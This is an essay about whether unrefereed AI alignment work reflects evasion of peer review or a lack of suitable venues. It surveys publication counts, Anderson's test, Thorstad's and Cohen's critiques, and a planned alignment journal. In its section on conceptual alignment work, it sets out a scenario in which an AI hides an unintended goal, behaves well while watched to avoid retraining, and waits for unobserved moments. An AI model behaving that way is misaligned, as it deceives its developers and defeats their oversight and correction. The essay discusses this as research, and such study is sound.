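# Why AI risk arguments often go unrefereed: evasion of scrutiny or lack of a suitable venue

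## What refereeing is, and which AI risk work goes without it

In refereeing, or peer review, a journal or conference asks independent experts to judge a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Most academic fields rely on it, and outsiders treat it as a rough mark of competence. AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, developed partly outside that system. Some of its best-known arguments, including arguments that advanced AI could kill everyone, first appeared as blog posts, forum essays and preprints (papers that authors post publicly without refereeing), and many have appeared only in those forms. The research group AI Impacts keeps a bibliography of such arguments, *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022). Its first three entries in alphabetical order are an essay on a personal blog, a paper on the preprint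 server arXiv and a series of conversations on the discussion site LessWrong.

AI risk work is commonly said to go unrefereed for one of two reasons. According to the evasion account, its authors avoid scrutiny they expect it to fail. According to the venue-mismatch account, no venue can judge it competently, or venues rejected it for reasons unrelated to its soundness. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) makes a mild version of the venue-mismatch complaint, asking major venues to separate the subareas of alignment in their submission tracks and to build matching pools of reviewers.

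### The steps of refereeing

An author first submits the manuscript to one journal or conference. Nearly all of them forbid submitting the same paper elsewhere at the same time, so each attempt ties it up for weeks or months. An editor then reads enough to decide whether the paper merits review. If not, the editor rejects it without sending it to referees, which academics call a desk rejection. Editors usually do this because the topic is outside the venue's scope, or because the paper looks too weak or too slight. An outsider can learn very little from a desk rejection about whether the argument holds, because usually no specialist has worked through it.

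A paper that gets past the editor goes to referees, typically two or three people who have published on the subject. The editor chooses them because authors would tend to pick friends. Referees normally stay anonymous so that they can be blunt. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, calls the review "single anonymized" if the referees know who wrote the paper and "double anonymized" if the author's identity is also hidden from them.

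Each referee writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. At a journal, a request for revision is often the best result an author can hope for in the first round. The author answers the objections and changes the text, the referees read it again, and this can go on for more than a year. The editor makes the final decision, but editors seldom publish over a firm objection, so in practice a referee can stop a paper.

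In this report, refereed work is work that a journal or conference accepted after independent experts, chosen by its editors, reviewed the manuscript and could have stopped publication. That power to block publication separates refereeing from ordinary expert feedback. If a think tank pays outside experts to comment on a report it will release anyway, their criticism may be useful, but the report is still unrefereed. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), from the American standards body for publishing, describes review models by whose identities are visible, whom the reviewers interact with, what the venue publishes about the review and whether readers can comment after publication. As Science Editor points out, the standard does not cover how a venue decides to accept a paper. That decision matters a good deal when judging an unrefereed argument.

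### Where AI work appears

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the most prominent. Conference review follows the same steps as journal review but is completed in a few months. Area chairs act as editors, software helps match thousands of submissions to a large pool of reviewers, and authors get a short period to respond to the reviews. There is normally no second round, so an author whose paper is rejected has to wait for another conference and start again, probably with different reviewers. Acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20 and 30% from 2019 to 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post.

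| Where the work appears | Who judges it beforehand | Refereed? |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | An editor and usually two or three referees, often over several rounds | Yes |
| Machine-learning conference, main programme | Area chairs and reviewers, usually in one round | Yes |
| Conference workshop | Reviewers who work fast and apply a lower bar | Lightly; the main-programme counts leave it out |
| Preprint server | Moderators, who check that a paper belongs there | No |
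| Laboratory or think-tank report | Colleagues, sometimes outsiders who cannot block release | No |
| Forum or blog | At most a site moderator; readers comment afterwards | No |

The most important forum for this subject is the Alignment Forum, which is linked to LessWrong and opened in 2018 for alignment researchers to discuss technical work in public.

A piece of work can move between rows. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper, was available by 2017 but came out in a journal only in 2020, according to Riedel and Deibel, who released a bibliographic database of AI safety research in December 2020. Anyone checking in 2018 would have found an unrefereed manuscript. So a recent preprint with no journal reference may still be awaiting review or publication.

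The preprint server arXiv has also become harder to use for some of this writing. In *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice of 31 October, arXiv announced that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a result, and a good deal of writing about AI risk does the same. Authors who can't get such a paper refereed now have fewer places to put it besides forums and personal sites. So if a recent argument appears only on a forum, that is weaker evidence than it used to be that its author never tried to publish it more formally.

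### Conceptual alignment work and agent foundations

Conceptual alignment work is mainly reasoning, not experiment, about how advanced AI could come to pursue unintended goals and what would prevent it. In one well-known argument, a system has picked up a goal its developers did not intend, and it understands that they will retrain it if they notice. It then serves its goal best by behaving well while they are watching and waiting for a time when they are not. If so, developers would see good behaviour in tests from both this system and a safe one. A critic has to dispute a premise, such as the claim that training produces stable hidden goals. Experiments can provide evidence about the premises, but the argument itself includes no data.

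Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents: how they should decide, reason about themselves and accept correction. Here the typical product is a theorem plus a claim about why it matters. Take an agent that performs an act only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the act is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. To approve the successor it has to prove, inside T, that the successor's proofs are trustworthy, which means proving for every act *a*:

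*If T proves "a is safe", then a is safe.*

A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits an agent's ability to verify its successor's proofs. The theorem applies to any consistent system T that is strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. When φ is "*a* is safe" and both agents use T, the first agent can establish that its successor's proofs are trustworthy only if T proves every act safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker proof system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

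A competent logician can check that derivation in an afternoon, but reasonable experts disagree about whether it shows anything about machines that don't work by searching for formal proofs.

In experimental safety research, people train or test actual models and report what happened. Interpretability researchers, for instance, look inside a neural network for the parts responsible for a given output. The division between the kinds of work is blurry but not arbitrary. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) used unsupervised machine learning to look for subfields in the alignment literature. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises the result as five clusters: foundational work, meant to supply theoretical frameworks for the rest; agents trained to act in some environment; tools such as language models; governance; and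 the study of human values. The clusters on agents and tools both have a large experimental literature.

### How large the unrefereed share is

There seems to be no current figure for the share of conceptual alignment or agent foundations work that goes unrefereed. Existing counts cover different years and different parts of the literature.

Riedel and Deibel came closest to recording what is needed, because their database labels each item by type, such as journal article, conference paper, manuscript, white paper or web content. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of traditionally formatted research that safety-focused organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items. They collected about 570 more items less systematically, covering earlier years, other organisations and blog posts. For technical safety research from all organisations, they had 92 traditionally formatted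 papers in 2019 and 82 in 2020. They also give figures for web content, 125 items in 2019 and 161 in 2020, but their wording leaves unclear whether these include the papers. If they do, posts made up about half of the 2020 items (79 of 161). If they don't, posts made up about two-thirds (161 of 243).

It would be a mistake to rely on either fraction. Riedel and Deibel call their selection of blog posts "very haphazard" and warn that a typical post is a smaller unit of research than a typical paper. They included only posts that had become notable, while their "traditional" papers include manuscripts and white papers that had no external refereeing. Their technical category includes a lot of experimental work as well as agent foundations, so the fraction for agent foundations alone could be quite different.

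Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 dataset held 2,138 items from the Alignment Forum and 707 from arXiv, about three to one. That ratio is unreliable because their coverage of arXiv after 2019 was incomplete and forum items range from brief questions to long technical essays. They did not record which items were refereed, and many arXiv papers are also conference papers. Their finding that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv is more useful, because the missing arXiv papers would have to be mostly theoretical to reverse it.

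*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a much newer count for refereed work. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 by title and abstract, though NeurIPS 2026 is not yet included. The model labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety and sorted those into 17 subfields. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, or from 0.3% to 8.3% of all accepted papers. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the safety papers, training methods for alignment for 457, and agent foundations for 27, a little over 1%.

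The scheme has no specific label for conceptual work. The closest are "scheming and deception", with 34 papers, and "strategy and forecasting", with 8, though a fair number of the 34 are probably experiments. Even if all of these are counted as conceptual, adding agent foundations brings the total to 69, or 3% of the safety papers. Some conceptual papers may be under other labels, such as the 164 on scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves).

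Some experimental topics are nearly absent too, so one should be careful about reading the 27 as a verdict on theory. The count has only 5 papers on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. Part of the explanation may be that each paper gets a single label, so a paper on a model organism of deception could be counted under deception. Another part is that the count covers only three machine-learning conferences, where philosophers and logicians would not normally send papers, and misses anything in their journals.

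The growth in refereed safety research also came mostly from people outside the dedicated safety community. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations, programmes or funders on the project's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the project could retrieve had such a link. These counts are lower bounds, and the project estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would not change the conclusion. Interpretability and adversarial robustness are now normal refereed subjects, but this does not mean that referees have passed the older arguments for why advanced AI might be dangerous.

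Another collection from 2026, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, covers nearly 4,000 papers but doesn't separate the refereed ones from the rest. Its compiler started from about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of those, and had the language model Claude pick out the ones about safety. The compiler acknowledges that this method will miss most blog posts, because it follows citations.

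None of these counts includes failed submissions, which seriously limits their use in choosing between the two accounts. If reviewers accepted agent foundations papers about as often as other papers at the three conferences, 27 acceptances would imply roughly 90 to 135 submissions over eight years, and hardly anyone would have tried. If reviewers accepted only one in twenty, the same 27 would imply 540 submissions, and a great many people would have tried and failed.

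### Why it went unrefereed, and whether it is sound

A layperson who learns that an argument was never refereed can ask why the author didn't publish it in a refereed venue and whether the argument is sound. It is easy to mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second. A critic who shows that a group of researchers avoids journals may conclude that their research is bad, and a defender who shows that a journal treated a paper unfairly may conclude that the paper is good.

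The reason a paper went unrefereed doesn't by itself show whether its argument is sound. An author can avoid referees out of vanity or impatience and still be right. A paper that an editor refused for a silly reason can still contain an error that no referee had the chance to find. Even if every unrefereed paper in the field had simply lacked a suitable venue, that would clear its authors of bad faith, but their arguments would still be unchecked.

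An author's reasons for not submitting a paper to a journal bear on its soundness when they reflect something the author knows about the argument. If the author holds the paper back because an expert would spot a flaw in it, that is good evidence of a flaw. Other authors never think of submitting because all the colleagues they want to reach read the forum, and this is no evidence either way. Both kinds of paper look the same to an outsider, who sees only a web page with no journal reference.

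## The case that authors avoid scrutiny

Most people can't check a climate model or a vaccine trial, yet they vote on policies that rest on such work. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that they can judge the experts instead, with no more than a high-school education and a web search. She lists evading peer review as one of the warning signs. Her reasons for including it are a good starting point for the evasion account because they don't depend on knowing an author's motives.

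### Anderson's test

A layperson first assesses an expert's competence, honesty and responsibility, and then looks for a consensus among the experts who pass. Anderson ranks competence on a ladder of eight rungs, with laypeople at the bottom. Scientists with a doctorate in the field are on the fifth rung, and those who regularly publish in its refereed journals are on the sixth. Above them are researchers whose findings other experts build on, and then the leaders of the field. Trust should rise steeply from the sixth rung up, so someone who posts only on forums would normally stop just below that rise. Laypeople judge honesty by looking for conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading use of evidence and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

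Anderson also counts evading peer review as a sign of irresponsibility. She lists four ways of doing it: refusing to share data for no good reason, describing methods too vaguely for others to repeat the work, failing to submit research to refereed journals, and taking ideas to the press or to politicians before putting them to experts. Another sign is repeating a claim after somebody has publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation, which she calls dialogic irrationality. A layperson can often spot this without understanding the subject, because a reply that only repeats the original claim doesn't have the form of an answer. She also counts it against experts if they promote crackpot theories on other subjects or publish in crackpots' venues.

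Anderson's reason is that an expert who makes a public claim asks people to take it on trust. Because they can't check it themselves, they need to know that people who can have had a chance to object and have received an answer. In her terms, an expert who ignores objections from competent colleagues is dogmatic, and one who expects the public's belief while refusing to answer to those colleagues is arrogant. An expert can have either fault without secretly doubting the claim. Even a sincere author who never submits anything withholds a check that readers depend on.

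Anderson applied the test to climate change. A survey of the refereed literature had found no paper that rejected human-caused warming. She concluded that the dissenters were either unwilling to submit their views or unable to get them past referees, and that either explanation counted against them. She also considered whether journals were refusing sound papers. If so, she wrote, the dissenters would have documented a substantial body of unfairly rejected papers, with the referees' comments and their own replies, but they hadn't.

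A small field would find it hard to demonstrate unfair treatment by producing rejected papers. If only a handful of alignment researchers ever submit, there will be few rejected papers even if journals treat every one of them badly. Climate dissenters had industry money and every reason to publicise an unfair rejection, so their failure to produce the documents is stronger evidence than the same failure by alignment researchers.

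A typical forum post about AI risk meets only some of the criteria on Anderson's list. Its author hasn't submitted it to a journal, but a conceptual argument has no data to withhold, and its whole method is on the page. Objections and replies usually appear directly below the post, so a reader can check for dialogic irrationality more easily than with most journal articles. A claim can also fail Anderson's criteria and still be true. Where experts have not yet reached a consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement.

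### Who counts as a peer

Philosophers and political theorists have questioned whether Anderson's markers of expertise deserve so much trust. Cormick and Edelsztein's *Scratching where it doesn’t itch* reports two objections. Neil Levy calls academic credentials "polluted", because ordinary people know that universities also chase funding and manage their reputations, and that referees have biases. Jeffrey Friedman objects that a layperson would need expertise to recognise a crackpot theory. He adds that a hierarchy of expertise gives power to whichever group has captured it.

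Cormick and Edelsztein think these objections may have answers. Even if polluted credentials aren't enough to establish expertise, a medical degree may still be necessary for expertise in medicine. If one group captured an entire science, perhaps nobody could refute it, but when the capture is only local, other people can still object.

It's less clear that these answers work for AI risk. Agent foundations has no standard degree, and it requires knowledge of logic, decision theory and machine learning, which few people have studied together. People accuse both sides of capture. Critics describe the alignment forums as an echo chamber. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue in their introduction to a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday* that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what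 mainstream computer science publications will print. The same issue also examines the AI safety community critically, so this argument isn't an excuse made by forum authors.

Michael Fuerstein raised a different objection to Anderson, that not all scientific claims are as clear-cut as global warming. A layperson who searches the web about supply-side economics, for example, finds confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replied that informed citizens ought to supply that report, since economists do agree that tax cuts at current American rates don't pay for themselves. Her reply works only where a consensus exists and nobody has explained it to the public. Experts disagree about whether training will give advanced AI systems stable hidden goals, so there is no consensus to report.

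Cormick and Edelsztein themselves object that the test is too closely tailored to climate denial. Climate deniers accept that a scientific consensus would be good evidence but claim that there isn't one, so it helps to show people that there is. Flat-earthers and opponents of vaccines tend to admit that the consensus exists but call it a deception, so pointing to it doesn't help. Someone who defends unrefereed AI risk work by saying that referees can't judge it is also disputing the value of the experts' verdict. But this complaint is much more modest than a conspiracy theory, and anyone with access to the referee reports can check it.

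Anderson's test presupposes a community of competent peers, because it requires accountability to others "with relevant expertise". Climate science has thousands of such people. But the test doesn't require peers to be journal referees. If nearly everyone who understands a subject reads one forum, an author who posts there and answers objections has partly met that standard.

But she also wants the community to be diverse. She thinks agreement among experts is strong evidence when they come from different fields and use different methods, because then they can correct each other's biases. A forum whose regulars all arrived through the same few books and organisations could have the competence but lack this diversity. A machine-learning conference could easily be diverse enough but not competent to judge a paper on decision theory.

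The case that authors avoid scrutiny is strongest for the parts of an argument that competent outsiders could check. Many logicians with no stake in AI risk could check the derivation from Löb's theorem, and many machine-learning researchers could comment on a claim about what training does to a network. The case is weaker for the step that connects the two, such as the claim that a theorem about idealised agents has consequences for real AI systems, because far fewer people have the background to judge it.

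### Thorstad's argument

In 2023 the philosopher David Thorstad made this case from an academic's point of view. He criticized research by effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them are concerned about AI risk, and his examples included alignment forums.

1. Refereeing separates good manuscripts from bad ones and improves those that get through.
2. It can do this because referees are independent specialists who can speak frankly and can stop publication.
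3. Forum publication lacks these features.
4. Readers therefore have less assurance that a forum post is sound.
5. Scholars who see the work judge much of it to be below standard, and think that it would have failed review.

Thorstad supports the first premise with surveys of researchers and studies that link reviewers' scores to later citations. Most of his essay is about the third premise. He argues that forums and blogs are often devoted to a single cause, so readers can't be confident that posts there are judged on their merits rather than on their agreement with the cause. Comments arrive after publication, and commenters have rarely spent years on the subject.

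Thorstad also thinks that people who comment under their own names will soften their criticism if they want to stay on good terms with the author or the author's funder. He makes the same complaint about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder that sometimes pays outside experts to review its reports but tends to tell authors who the reviewers are. He had never heard of a bad review leading Open Philanthropy to scrap a report.

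These contrasts are mostly accurate and support the fourth step, but they show only that nobody has checked the work as referees would. To show that the work is bad, Thorstad needs the fifth premise, and he gives little evidence for it. He offers his own report of what academics think, says that almost any professor at a leading university would agree, and cites one published critique of a safety company.

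Thorstad's report is also somewhat circular. He says that scholars think the work falls short because it hasn't been peer reviewed, and that most of them don't read it. Their low opinion therefore results partly from the missing review and isn't independent evidence about quality. It would count for more where scholars have read claims about their own subjects and found mistakes. Thorstad says this also happens, but he gives no examples in that passage.

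A researcher who commented on a copy of the essay had seen nothing of the kind. Other authors had cited the preprint of the researcher's paper 97 times and the refereed version 7 times, and the only complaint the researcher could remember about the preprint being unrefereed came from an effective altruism forum. One anecdote doesn't refute Thorstad, but attitudes to preprints differ a lot between fields, including between philosophy and machine learning.

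Alongside his fifth premise, Thorstad says scholars think people are using forums to pass off work that couldn't survive rigorous evaluation. "Passing off" suggests a motive, whereas the rest of the argument is about quality. To get from quality to motive, a critic would have to add that the authors had a competent venue available, expected to fail there because of weaknesses they recognised, and posted on a forum for that reason. Thorstad doesn't argue for any of this, and doesn't need to, since he concludes only that effective altruists should use peer review more.

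Another of his observations makes the accusation harder to sustain. He says that scholars are alarmed by how confident these authors are in unusual views, including that AI has a sizeable chance of killing everyone. People who are overconfident in an argument don't usually expect it to fail on its merits, and are more likely to think that the referees would be wrong. Overconfidence is a good reason to distrust a piece of work, but it doesn't fit the strict form of the evasion account, in which the author knows about the flaw, because it suggests that the author hasn't noticed it.

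Thorstad's own practice shows how an author can skip refereeing without hiding anything. He published this argument on his blog, where he says a typical post takes him about four hours and a typical paper about four months. He advises readers to rely on the papers.

### Critics who take the risk seriously

Michael Cohen, who takes AI risk seriously, makes a similar case. When he wrote it, he was a doctoral student working on technical AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%.

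Cohen's main argument is that a small group that thinks it can do better than peer review should assume it is mistaken. Many communities have tried hard to work out how a group can find the truth together, he argues, and almost every academic discipline has settled on peer review. He counts as peer review any process in which the whole technically competent community comes to agree that a piece of work is correct, a definition broad enough to cover Einstein's work. Such a process isn't refereeing, because nobody in it can stop publication. He argues that forum comments and votes don't meet even this broad definition, and that academics would laugh at the suggestion that they do.

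He also offers some explanations, though he says the case doesn't depend on them. Commenters often aren't experts, and they can't block a post, so authors take them less seriously. If an author and a critic are still arguing six replies down, the post stays as written and hardly anyone reads the exchange.

He also describes how a weak claim can become accepted. Someone writes a post that makes a claim feel intuitive, and readers call it worth looking into. Once enough people have said so, the claim sounds plausible, and researchers begin work that assumes it. His example is the belief that a sufficiently advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably kill everyone. He knew of refereed work that argued something similar about reinforcement learners, which learn by pursuing reward, but of none about imitators. He thinks the claim about imitators is false.

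The weak point in Cohen's case is its appeal to convention. Many people have tried to find out whether peer review works in general, but very few have tried to find out whether the referees available to an alignment researcher can judge conceptual arguments about AI, so there isn't much conventional wisdom on that question to defer to. Cohen's own experience is better evidence. His argument that extinction is likely under certain conditions passed review at a venue backed by AAAI, a major association of AI researchers, and he names several other venues, including the philosophy journal *Synthese*, as likely to have competent and receptive reviewers. If he's right, authors who say they have nowhere to submit haven't looked very hard. But he was writing about reinforcement learning, which most AI referees know well, so his success is weaker evidence about the prospects for work on agent foundations.

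A dispute under his post shows how hard it is to settle technical disagreements on a forum. Cohen complained that the community had ignored a refereed theorem of his, which he described as proving that a certain agent, with one parameter set high enough, will not aim to kill everyone. A commenter replied that the theorem depended on restrictive assumptions, and that writing for referees encourages people to choose assumptions that make the mathematics tractable but the result less relevant. Someone else pointed out that refereed papers at least state their assumptions. Cohen said that the first commenter had misdescribed one of the theorem's assumptions, and the commenter added a note saying so but stood by the criticism. The exchange ended there, with no editor to decide who was right.

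The most detailed criticism of a single organisation is of Conjecture, a London company founded in late 2021 to do alignment research. It appears in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), by two anonymous critics who describe themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. Conjecture had raised about $10 million and published mainly on the Alignment Forum, with no refereed articles. The critics thought all its public research together would not meet even the lower bar for a workshop paper.

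*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argued that Conjecture's posts often left assumptions unstated and seemed to cherry-pick evidence. One widely read post treated language models as simulators that can play many characters, and ended with bold speculation without rigorous argument or data to support it. The critics urged the company to set up internal peer review and turn its best projects into conference papers. Its chief executive was also giving podcast and press interviews and talking to British policymakers, so the company would have fallen short of Anderson's rule about going to experts first.

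Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. Thorstad cites this refusal as a bad sign, but he leaves out the rest of the reply. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and said that it had already written about this publicly. It also repeated a standing offer to debate anyone in public, which the critics turned down for lack of time. A commenter with no stake in the company said that Conjecture had labelled most of its posts as preliminary, and that early publication lets other people find mistakes sooner.

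The critique is fairly good evidence that Conjecture, a well-funded group, published weak research without refereeing. It is poor evidence of concealment, because a company that admits its output is weak and asks for a public debate isn't hiding much. But a debate is no substitute for refereeing. The critics complain that Conjecture's leaders tend to answer criticism with many counter-arguments that miss the point, and a debate would reward that. The critique is also unrefereed and anonymous, and some of its claims rest on private conversations that readers can't check.

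### Three strengths of the charge

People who accuse authors of avoiding scrutiny may mean that the authors are hiding a weakness they know about, prefer a friendly audience, or don't care what outsiders think. Each of these accusations needs its own evidence.

To show concealment, a critic needs evidence that the author knew of the flaw. A message admitting it would be enough, as would a forum post that repeats an error a referee had already identified and doesn't mention the referee's report. A pattern could also help, such as an author regularly submitting strong papers and holding back those that colleagues had doubts about. Dialogic irrationality is weaker evidence, because a dogmatist who is certain of being right behaves the same way. Thorstad, Cohen and Conjecture's critics don't document any cases of concealment.

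An author may sincerely believe an argument and still choose readers who already accept its premises. To establish this, a critic would want evidence that the author passed over a competent but less sympathetic venue that would have taken about the same effort, or answered insiders while ignoring outsiders. There is a fair amount of circumstantial evidence that this happens. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied the AI safety community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that how the community recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other.

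The Alignment Forum's membership rules are consistent with the view that authors avoid scrutiny. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that new members have to earn the trust of existing ones, typically by posting good work on LessWrong, and that being a professional alignment researcher isn't enough. Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, quotes a paper that makes a similar criticism of studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims. According to the paper, a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of these studies, and all of them belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, so they may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

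If this diagnosis is right, a layperson should worry most about the premises that everyone on the forum shares. Readers who accept those premises can still catch a bad inference, and many enjoy doing so, but they are much less likely to object to a premise they have all taken for granted for years.

The mildest charge is that authors are indifferent to peer review. If so, they won't bother to submit even their best work, but they will answer outside critics who come to them. Some testimony supports this. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in machine-learning venues. Transformer lists three of them: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are busy and nobody wants to. Someone who prefers a friendly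 audience could also give the first reason, and the second is about skill. None of the three is an admission of fear, but authors who feared referees would be unlikely to admit it, so these answers do little to rule out concealment.

A critic could distinguish the two milder charges, indifference to review and preference for a friendly audience, by asking whether an author would accept help with submission. If a colleague offered to format the paper, submit it to a competent but unsympathetic journal and handle the correspondence, an indifferent author would have little reason to refuse, but one who wanted a friendly audience would still have a reason.

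## The case that no venue fits the work

An offer to submit someone's paper to a competent journal is useful only if such a journal exists. Defenders of unrefereed AI risk work often say that none does. They can mean quite different things by this, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

| What the author may mean | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No venue has the topic in scope | Desk rejections from every plausible venue that give scope as the reason | One respectable venue that invites such papers |
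| Venues cover the topic but lack competent referees | Reports that misread the argument, or miss errors that specialists then find | Specialists who read the paper separately and raise the same objections |
| Venues apply unsuitable standards | Reports that find no mistake but reject for lack of data or benchmark gains | Acceptances of papers that have neither |
| Venues are too slow | Decisions that arrive after the question has lost its interest | Papers that stay unrefereed for years while people still argue about them |
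| Referees dislike the subject | The same argument doing worse when it mentions superintelligence | Acceptance rates as high as for comparable papers on other subjects |

An author can lack a suitable venue even if each of these complaints is false of most venues. Philosophy journals might be too slow, machine-learning conferences might insist on experiments, and workshops might accept nearly anything. To refute the claim that no venue fits, a critic has to name one that would have suited the particular paper.

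### What the founders of a new journal say

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues give the fullest diagnosis in *An Alignment Journal*, an April 2026 post that set out plans for a refereed alignment journal. They find fault with every existing kind of venue, for different reasons. (Jess Riedel had also compiled the 2020 bibliographic database with Deibel.)

Traditional journals can publish relevant work in fields from mathematics to philosophy, they write, but often lack expertise in the alignment literature or the problems that motivate it. They are also slow, expensive and conservative. Machine-learning conferences publish some strong safety research but put too much weight on short-term gains in AI capabilities. Their referees come from a restricted pool and are rushed and poorly motivated, and the conferences often have no place for research outside conventional computer science. Workshops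 sometimes attract good papers, but they filter poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't provide formal publication.

Riedel and colleagues criticize forums and preprint servers nearly as harshly. They call the feedback there "extremely uneven and illegible" and say that only the most popular work can count on deep expert review. The journal's founders evidently disagree with defenders of the Alignment Forum, who sometimes say that its readers already do the job of referees.

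Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, had argued for a similar journal in 2021, in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. He gave two examples of work that traditional venues would be reluctant to take. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training could produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, and *Logical Induction* describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Shimi expected a conference like NeurIPS to give useful reviews of the papers it did accept, but he thought the reviews would rarely address what alignment researchers care about. He asked readers to correct him if he was wrong about this, and when he repeated the point in a reply, he called it an assumption.

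A forum commenter who was also considering a journal gave four reasons why alignment researchers don't submit their work. Venues are so slow that a four-month turnaround counts as good. They have too few expert referees to keep reviews from dwelling on distractions. The reviews often show little effort. Many alignment researchers also never learned to write a machine-learning paper, so they have bad experiences at conferences and give up.

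All three diagnoses include a shortage of referees who know the subject. They differ about speed. The commenter puts it first, but Shimi thought it a minor problem because papers in fields that use arXiv are old news by the time a conference takes place. None of the diagnoses includes hostility to the subject among referees. The founders come closest when they call journals conservative, but they describe that as a fault of journals in general.

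The commenter's fourth reason concerns a skill rather than the venues. Doctoral students in machine learning spend a year or two acquiring it, and the commenter thought much of that training useful in its own right. The commenter also says that criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and hard work to use, so researchers probably seek less of it than they should. This is a mild version of the charge that authors prefer a friendly audience, from someone who believes the venues are bad. The same researcher can lack a suitable venue and also prefer a friendly audience.

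Nearly all of these witnesses are insiders, and the founders of a journal have an obvious interest in showing that the field needs one. They describe the problem in general terms, without submission counts or examples of mistreated papers. A more basic problem is that an author will say the referee didn't understand the paper whether an incompetent referee misjudged sound work or the paper was confused, so the complaint alone should hardly change anyone's opinion of the work.

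Referee reports are better evidence, and they are sometimes available. Riedel and colleagues mention that several machine-learning conferences make their rejections public. Where the reviews are public too, a reader can see whether the referee misunderstood the argument or found a flaw in it.

The complaint that no venue fits is also more credible when it comes from people who don't need an excuse for avoiding peer review. *The Alignment Journal* (2026), which announces the journal's editors and scope, lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford among the senior editors. Both are established academics who have had no trouble getting published. Their involvement suggests that they see a gap in the existing venues, although people join editorial boards for many reasons and these two may not endorse the whole argument.

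### Scope and standards

The claim that no venue's scope covers this work is now false. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* invited papers for the association's 2026 conference. The three big machine-learning conferences have also accepted a few agent foundations papers. Even in 2021, a commenter on Shimi's post reported that several conferences had recently added AI safety keywords so that authors could direct their papers to interested reviewers.

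Some people who say there is no venue seem to mean that there is no prestigious one. Another of Shimi's commenters pointed out that a journal of artificial general intelligence existed and had published some safety work. The commenter had heard some safety researchers say that a paper published there probably wasn't worth reading, and others recommend it as a last resort for work that a "real conference" had rejected. An author may have good career reasons to avoid a journal like that, but its low standing doesn't show that the topic was out of scope.

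The complaint about unsuitable standards is more plausible. A reviewer with several papers to read in a few weeks will be tempted to look for a higher score on a familiar test, because that is easy to judge. *The Alignment Journal* instead asks for a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were removed. Its editors felt the need to say that such a claim can be "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong".

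Machine-learning conferences have started to make room for arguments, though. NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which the track's chairs call "argumentative work" (NeurIPS (2026)). For the track's second year, in 2026, NeurIPS promised a broader scope and clearer definitions of rigour. The track probably suits an essay that takes a stand on a question machine-learning researchers already discuss, but it's less clear that it would suit a long derivation about idealised agents. It also began only in 2025, so authors who were deciding where to publish before then can't be faulted for not using it.

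A referee who asks for data isn't always applying the wrong standard. Suppose a paper argues that advanced AI will deceive its developers, partly on the premise that training tends to produce stable hidden goals. A referee who asks for evidence of that premise has found the argument's weakest point. The same request would be silly if the paper only claimed to prove a theorem. Authors could describe either request as "they wanted experiments", so it matters which part of the paper the referee was asking about.

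### Whether competent referees are available

Outsiders agree that conference reviewing is under strain. Zou and Thakkar, writing for the organisers of ICLR 2025, say that submissions to AI conferences are rising fast and that authors increasingly complain about low-quality reviews. A year later, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the conference, a little over four each on average (ICLR, 2026).

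But this strain affects every subject. Interpretability papers get hasty reviews too, and the big conferences still accept plenty of them. To explain why so little agent foundations work appears there, a defender needs to show that it gets lower-quality reviews than other work, or that hasty reviewing harms it more.

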